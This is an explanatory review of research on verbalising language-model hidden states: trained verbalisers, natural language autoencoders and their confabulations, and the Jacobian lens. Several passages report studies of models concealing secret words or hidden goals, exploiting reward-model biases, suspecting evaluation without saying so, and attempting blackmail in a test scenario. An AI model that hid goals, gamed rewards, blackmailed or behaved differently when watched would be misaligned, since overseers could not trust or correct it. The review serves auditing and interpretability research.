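Untrained patching relies on a model interpreting vectors in places where they don't normally appear. Training can teach the model to interpret them there, and can reward it for describing the hidden state accurately rather than continuing the text plausibly. Training requires hidden states whose contents the researchers already know.

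LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about hidden states, and it takes the correct answers from system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chat model before a conversation. In its synthetic training conversations, the system prompt tells the assistant, for example, to talk like a pirate. The researchers collect hidden states from part of the conversation, insert them into a second copy of the model and ask a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Fine-tuning makes the copy more likely to give the answer that matches the system prompt.

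The results on PersonaQA suggest that this is not enough to stop guessing. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen and colleagues tried more varied training. Their mixture has about a million examples of three kinds:

- the system-prompt questions from LatentQA;
- yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive;
- a task in which the verbaliser sees the hidden states of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must write up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

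The third task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. The verbaliser never has to predict the tokens whose hidden states it receives, so it can't simply copy tokens out of those states.

The verbaliser's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder per hidden state and the question. Instead of replacing the placeholder's hidden state h, the method adds the inspected vector v to it, rescaled to the same length:

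h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This spares the user from choosing a length for each vector. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each verbaliser only on hidden states from the original model, then used it on fine-tuned versions of that model. The verbaliser could not have learned facts that appeared only in the fine-tuning data, so accuracy above chance on those facts is good evidence that the information came through the hidden states.

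One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without writing it. The verbaliser produced the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier interpretability method did so 4% of the time. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions that it had been trained not to reveal. The verbaliser identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompts the model did better than the verbaliser.

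The researchers also built a shuffled version of PersonaQA. On the open models, the verbaliser's accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would be right roughly 3 to 5% of the time, and the untrained verbaliser did hardly better than that. The trained verbaliser does seem to recover information held only in the inspected model. A verbaliser for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, reached 35%, but narrower training mixtures did about equally well on that model.

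Still, at 14% accuracy, 86% of the answers were wrong. The verbaliser isn't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low. A researcher who doesn't know the secret word has no simple way to tell a correct answer from a guess.

The question can also suggest an answer. A verbaliser asked whether a hidden state represents the user as Russian may answer yes because the question makes that plausible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own question-answering verbalisers and found that simple rewording could change the verbalisers' scores by about 10%. One verbaliser, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

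### Rebuilding the hidden state from the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remove the question altogether and check the description against the vector itself. Their natural language autoencoder combines two language models, both starting as copies of the inspected model. The verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector AR(z), its estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

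loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

If the description z omits something important about the hidden state h, the reconstructor can't recover it and the loss rises. Comparing the reconstruction with h requires no labels or questions, only hidden states from ordinary text.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given such vectors, so training starts with a summarising task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads short pieces of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these notes from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the notes. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of a vector, and training makes those with a lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the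 verbaliser's text close to ordinary language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of hidden states from their mean. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and after reinforcement learning the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

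This test improves on SelfIE's score because it covers the whole description and penalises omissions. The descriptions also gave useful leads. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They could confirm this lead by finding the data, regardless of what had produced the description.

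### How often the descriptions are wrong

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model extracted claims about the text from each description and judged whether they were true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved.

Most of the false claims were related to the passage. A description might correctly give the topic as the Joseon dynasty, then name a source or a king that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so users can look for recurrence as a practical check. All of these findings concern claims about the input, which one can check against the passage,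 unlike the more interesting claims about what the model intends or suspects.

Other researchers found that reinforcement learning made the descriptions less plausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, studied Qwen2.5-7B and counted a statement as plausible if it fitted the source text, such as a claim that a passage about greyhounds concerns dogs. The share of plausible statements fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end.

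*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. All the scores improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. Extensions to the method, which include letting the verbaliser use hidden states from several layers and positions, reduced the number of false claims.

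### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The loss applies to the description as a whole, so a sentence that the reconstructor does not use does not increase the loss. A false sentence can even reduce it. If a passage is about a Joseon king and the description names the wrong one, the name still indicates that the passage is about Korean royalty, which moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to the true vector than giving no name would.

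Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence of this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were noisy for individual passages, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one sentence.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used rival descriptions to measure the problem. Across 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true account of a hidden state with accounts of other hidden states, and the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account won only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The proposed explanation is that reconstruction rewards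 a description for distinguishing its hidden state from others, which it can do even with several details wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a successful reconstruction proves the text carries enough information to recreate the vector, but not that the text explains it correctly.

In the extreme case, the verbaliser and the reconstructor could share a code. If the verbaliser always writes about baking when the passage is about dogs, and the reconstructor learns this rule, the reconstruction can be excellent while every sentence is false. The Alignment Forum post tested this by having Claude write deliberately bad guesses for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as a normal one, although only 0.7% of its statements were plausible, up from 0.08% before reinforcement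 learning. At least in this small model, the descriptions seem to get most of their accuracy from the initial summaries, and the reconstruction loss does little to keep them accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the exact wording or order. These tests wouldn't detect the baking code, because the altered text would still be about baking.

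There is also a mathematical reason why squared error can't separate some good descriptions from bad ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that a description usually fits many possible hidden states. The reconstructor minimises squared error by outputting the average of those states, so two descriptions that fit different sets of states get the same error if the sets have the same average.

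Suppose a hidden state is a single number whose true value is 1. Description A fits the values −1 and 1, each half the time. Description B fits 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The values average 0 under both descriptions, so comparing the average with the true value gives both a squared error of 1. But A gives the true value a probability of 50%, while B rules it out. The two also have the same average error over all the values they fit, so more training data wouldn't help.

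Lek and colleagues therefore replace the single estimate with a model of the whole distribution of hidden states that fit a description, and reward the verbaliser for making the true state likely. In this example, A would score higher. In experiments on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, their method, Flow-NLA, kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training and slowed the growth of confabulation. However, a shared code could presumably satisfy the method's objective too.

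### Changing the vector and comparing the descriptions

If a description comes from the hidden state, a known change to the state should change the description in a predictable way. Researchers can test this without knowing everything the state contains.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with word analogies. For example, they added the vectors for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the vector for "man". If the meanings combine in the same way, the description should mention "queen". Across four open models and some 30,000 combinations, the descriptions named the target word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. In some cases, the third word alone might have suggested the target, as "woman" might suggest "queen", but among analogies where it never did, descriptions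 of the combined vector still named the target 77 to 82% of the time. We would not expect a verbaliser that merely generated words associated with a recognised topic to omit the subtracted word so consistently.

The same researchers ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same text and subtracted one hidden state from the other. This should cancel most of what the two states share, including information about the input, which addresses Li and colleagues' worry that a description only restates the text. For models trained to conceal a secret word, descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. The method could also work at positions before the user's message, where the hidden states can't depend on anything the user wrote.

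Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to test claims about whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested, which they couldn't observe. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and recorded whether any mentioned a test. At least one did in 4% of responses from ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, although in seven of those ten Claude never expressed this suspicion in its output.

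That comparison alone is ambiguous, because the verbaliser is also a language model and might detect a typical exam question in the hidden state, then add the word "evaluation" itself. More convincingly, the researchers kept the prompts the same and added a vector for awareness of being tested to Claude's hidden states, or subtracted it. In all six tests where they did this, mentions of evaluation went up when they added the vector and down when they subtracted it. The descriptions therefore do respond to the relevant direction, though this doesn't give the probability that any single mention is correct. They can also miss what is there. In one test, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions at tokens right next to that remark didn't mention the suspicion.

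One can also edit the description and test whether the change affects the model's output. In one poem, the first line ended with "grab it", and the description suggested that Claude planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's hidden state. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or a rhyme such as "house" about half the time.

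This shows that the reconstructor can produce directions that affect the model in the expected way. It's weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a strong push towards "mouse" might have had the same effect even if Claude had planned nothing. Replacing the hidden state with the vector from the edited description is a more direct test of the description, but it had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

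### Separating reading from answering

When a verbaliser answers a question wrongly, the error could come from reading the vector or from working out the answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits these steps between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from the hidden state, without being given any question. The second answers questions from that reconstruction, without access to the hidden state. If the answer includes an invented name, one can check whether the name was already in the reconstruction.

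The first model learns to reconstruct text, then learns to prefer its better attempts. The reward depends on how well a reconstruction supports answers about the gist and the details, and on whether its names and numbers match the original. The check on names and numbers targets the kind of specific claim autoencoders often get wrong. With hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored 61% on questions about the source texts, compared with 47% for LatentQA and 42% for an activation oracle. It also invented patient names far less often in tests on clinical summaries.

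The score may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the same Qwen model supplied the training reward and graded the results. After four rounds of preference training, 28% of the reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from under 1%. The more basic limitation is that the method is designed to recover the input text. It can reduce false statements about what the model read, but the training does not reward reporting what the model concluded from that text.

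Using a different model as the decoder could help identify what the decoder itself adds to a description, provided that model can read the vectors. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states with the LatentQA method, accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% when Llama read its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does much better by training an adapter that converts each model's vectors into inputs for a shared decoder. Reading Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller Qwen3-4B gave almost the same overlap with the reference answers as reading it with Llama itself (0.274 and 0.286 on ROUGE-L). In further tests, training the decoder mainly improved how it handled the task, while the adapter supplied the facts specific to each input.

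Researchers can give one hidden state to several decoders and compare their descriptions. A detail that appears in only one description is more likely to be that decoder's addition. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar web text will mostly have learned the same facts, such as that Mount Everest attracts tourists, and can supply them even if the hidden state doesn't contain them.

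## Does a better single-token lens remove the need for generated descriptions?

Generated descriptions can contain confabulations. A single-token lens leaves much less room for them, which is a good reason to try to improve it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its output is still a ranked list of single tokens, but the list often includes concepts that the model is using without outputting them. For example, it shows "spider" while the model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has.

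### How the Jacobian lens works

The attribute lens already used a Jacobian, the table of slopes between an earlier and a later hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these tables for ordinary text rather than for one relation. They build the lens for layer l in three steps.

1. Run the model on a text and take the hidden state at position t after layer l.
2. Calculate the slopes between that hidden state and the final-layer hidden states at position t and at every later position t′.
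3. Average the slopes over all these positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's training data.

The result is one square matrix per layer:

J(l) = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l)

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix takes the place of running all the layers between l and the last layer L. The usual output step then gives the scores:

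JacobianLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(J(l) h(l))

(For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took slopes up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.)

In the toy model, the logit lens decoded the middle hidden state (1, 5, 7) as "jazz", but the model's output was "trumpet". Suppose that, on average, a small change in the third entry at the middle layer produces an equal change in the first entry at the final layer, a change in the first produces an equal change in the third, and the second entry passes through unchanged. J then turns (1, 5, 7) into (7, 5, 1), and the output step gives "trumpet" a probability of 70%. The logit lens was wrong because it treated the middle layer's entries as if they already had their final meaning.

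Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of a concept in one text. In a question about legs, slightly strengthening "spider" in the hidden state makes "8" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't, but it often makes the word "spider" more likely at some point, so that effect remains in the average.

| Lens | Vector passed to the output step | Source of the map |
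|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | None |
| Tuned lens | A h + b | Training to match the model's next-token distribution |
| Attribute lens | β W h + b | Slopes averaged over a few examples of one relation |
| Jacobian lens | J h | Slopes averaged over general text, including later positions |

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J set to the identity. Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues use to justify an extension of their lens, also relates the Jacobian lens to trained maps. If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, and the final state depended only on the state the lens is applied to, the averaged Jacobian would equal the least-squares regression matrix. The Jacobian lens would then be almost the same as the linear shortcuts of 2023.

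Neither condition holds in a real model. The final state also depends on other positions, and regression picks up anything that tends to occur with a hidden state, whether or not that state causes it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains more intuitively how regression differs from the Jacobian in one of the responses Anthropic invited, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When the hidden state represents basketball, regression predicts what the final layer will hold, including everything that later layers usually compute from it. The Jacobian estimates which words would become more likely if the hidden state represented basketball very slightly more strongly.

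### What the new lens recovers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. To answer each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as an intermediate result in arithmetic or a planned rhyme. They counted the concept as found if it appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and word associations, but large for multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing in the rhyme and association sets, where the next token at the tested position was a line break or a full stop.

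One question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments below them. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the model, as expected from a lens trained to match the final output.

The ranking reverses for next-token prediction. The tuned lens is the best at every depth and the Jacobian lens is the worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. The Jacobian lens would therefore look like a step backwards by the measure that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used to compare Patchscopes with lenses, even though it is better for finding out what the model is working with.

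### Does the model use what the lens shows?

At each layer, a token's direction is its row of W_U multiplied by J(l). Researchers can swap two concepts by measuring how much of each direction a hidden state contains, then exchanging the two amounts and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

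Gurnee and colleagues also made swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write in their survey that the older lenses largely can't be used for interventions in this way. These swaps changed the answer less often than with the newer lens, and removing such a direction had about half the effect on the model's output in two-step questions.

Swapping one concept for another might insert the new answer directly, because the direction for a concept such as "spider" might already contain some of its answer, "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The concept swaps took effect earlier than the answer swaps, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive.

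The swaps work better for some kinds of concepts than for others. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. In the full set, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps failed in all 48. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the tokens.

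The readable part of a hidden state is also small. There are more tokens than entries in the vector, so combinations of all the token directions could reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only about 25 directions at a time, each with a positive weight, and call the set of vectors these combinations can produce the J-space. The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

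The J-space is small but has a large effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers estimated the direction of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is stronger evidence than similar results about what the model reports, because the lens already selects directions for their effect on output.

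### Reproductions on open models

Nanda's team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He believes that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the Jacobian lens gives approximate access to it. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses in safety audits, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

He also attributes the lens's advantage to its use of later positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the last token of the name, although that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that takes later positions into account can find it. He reads the paper's comparisons as showing that versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent across versions.

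Other researchers have applied the lens to open models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses it on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to test whether an AI agent that gives in to a majority still represents its original premise. For Gemma, the publicly available lens came from the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model with only 100 sequences. However, the self-described beginner who tested token frequency on GPT-2 small in a LessWrong post presented the work as a failed replication. GPT-2 small is far smaller than the models in the original paper, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

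A plain average may not be the best choice either. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most positions contribute mainly noise to the average, and that keeping only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest Jacobians improves the lens significantly.

### What the list still can't express

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts with a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection". In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the lens shows "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of each content word in a name and takes the best rank, which works only for names that researchers already expect.

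One extension, the template lens, adds directions for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that end just before the word would appear, and the researchers average the model's hidden states at those points. They then subtract the average over other words and rescale the result so that directions with a lot of ordinary variation count for less. On two-step questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens became much less accurate as the concepts got longer, while the template lens's accuracy stayed about the same. The template lens can show "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

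The researchers generated phrases with their oracle lens, which trains one model to propose short phrases and another to convert each phrase into a direction. Training rewards sets of phrases whose directions add up to a good approximation of the hidden state. In the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him", which express relations that the list of tokens can't.

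This is very close to a natural language autoencoder, but the converter stays fixed while the phrase-writing model learns, so the two can't develop a shared code during that stage. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this makes confabulation less likely. But keeping the converter fixed also makes the reconstruction less complete; in Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance after rescaling. So the best extension of the lens to phrases is itself a method for generating descriptions, with tighter constraints.

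A list of concepts also doesn't show how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight".

The early layers are still mostly unreadable with the Jacobian lens. In Sonnet 4.5, its useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, after which it mainly shows the next token. The name of a country in the input does start to appear after a few layers, but only if the input is unambiguous. With Patchscopes, Vicuna 13B identified Diana at just 15% of its depth. That was a different and much older model, but nothing in the Jacobian lens results suggests that the lens could replace descriptions of names in such early layers.

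Even in the middle layers, a model can use a concept that doesn't appear in the lens's list of tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and swapping them changed the answer.

Self-decoding may not do better with such content. In one experiment, the researchers inserted parts of concept vectors into Claude's hidden states while it read a question about whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude often reported the J-space part of a concept but rarely the remainder, even when they inserted it several times more strongly. If models can mainly report what is in the J-space, an untrained Patchscope may be limited to much the same content as the lens, although it can express it in sentences. A trained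 verbaliser might learn to read content outside the J-space.

### Lenses and descriptions on the same tasks

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with natural language autoencoders by giving each to an automated auditor, a Claude model that investigates transcripts. The auditor assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts. It could read a hidden state at any token, either as an autoencoder's description or as the lens's top 25 tokens from one layer. Another model scored its answers and evidence out of ten.

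In four of the six transcripts, the two tools led to similar scores. The descriptions did clearly better in the other two, with 10.0 against 4.5 in a case of reward hacking and 9.9 against 6.0 in a case where the model answered an English message in Russian. In the reward hacking case, the lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor found suggestive but too vague to show whether the model suspected a test.

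However, the correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder study, so the comparison favoured the autoencoder. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed no Russian tokens before that word, and the auditor lost points for rejecting the claim. The scores don't show whether the lens missed something or the original description was wrong about the timing.

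In a different comparison, the Jacobian lens did better than an activation oracle, a trained verbaliser. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether a hidden state at the start of the assistant's turn predicts that the model will emit a certain marker in its response. It reports AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On WildChat, a collection of user conversations, the lens reached 0.821 with an extended list of relevant words, and the oracle reached 0.562.

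The lens's result depended on the choice of words. Anthropic's own readout scored 0.676 on the same conversations. Its median across four benchmarks was 0.531, hardly better than guessing, while the extended word list had a median of 0.717. Even the extended list was close to chance on one benchmark.

Tasks like this suit a lens because the answer is a single property, which a few well-chosen tokens can indicate without showing how they relate to each other. The same applies to models trained to conceal one word, a test that Cywiński and colleagues introduced. If the secret word is a single token, it has its own row in W_U. The grader checks only whether that word appears, so a description gets no credit for explaining what the model is doing with it.

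However, in the test by Karvonen and colleagues, even the trained verbaliser usually missed the secret word, and the best earlier interpretability method did much worse. The test predates the Jacobian lens, so it couldn't include it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned oracles, which are trained verbalisers, can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a word is weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't contain it.

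A more complicated secret shows more clearly how finding a word differs from understanding it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this goal. At the start of its responses, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias", even on unrelated questions. The logit lens showed neither word, and neither appeared for a model without the hidden goal. The two words would give an auditor good reason to look further, but they fit a model that avoids bias as well as one that exploits it. A sentence could distinguish between the two.

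### Cost, repeatability and checking

The Jacobian lens needs little compute compared with a trained verbaliser. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on only ten texts beat both older lenses. For each text, fitting takes one backward pass per entry of the hidden state, where a backward pass is the calculation that finds slopes. For a model with 5,120 entries, ten texts require 51,200 backward passes over short texts, which computers can process in batches. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication and the usual output step, while an autoencoder may generate hundreds of tokens to describe a single hidden state.

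Its readings are also easy to repeat, because the same matrix and hidden state always give the same list, whereas sampled descriptions vary. *Silent Dissent* used a reimplementation of the fitting code that matched the original to within one part in a hundred million on a shared model. People can still disagree about what a list means, and Gurnee and colleagues sometimes couldn't make sense of the top tokens, even in the middle layers.

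The lens's biggest practical advantage may be that each token it lists comes with a direction that researchers can remove. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these tokens and related ones, the share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses. This confirms that the model used the directions, but it doesn't establish exactly what the "fictional" direction represents.

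A sentence such as "the model suspects that the emails are part of a test" has no single direction to remove. Researchers can edit the sentence and convert both versions back into vectors, as in the rabbit and mouse experiment, but the result then also depends on how well a second trained model converts them.
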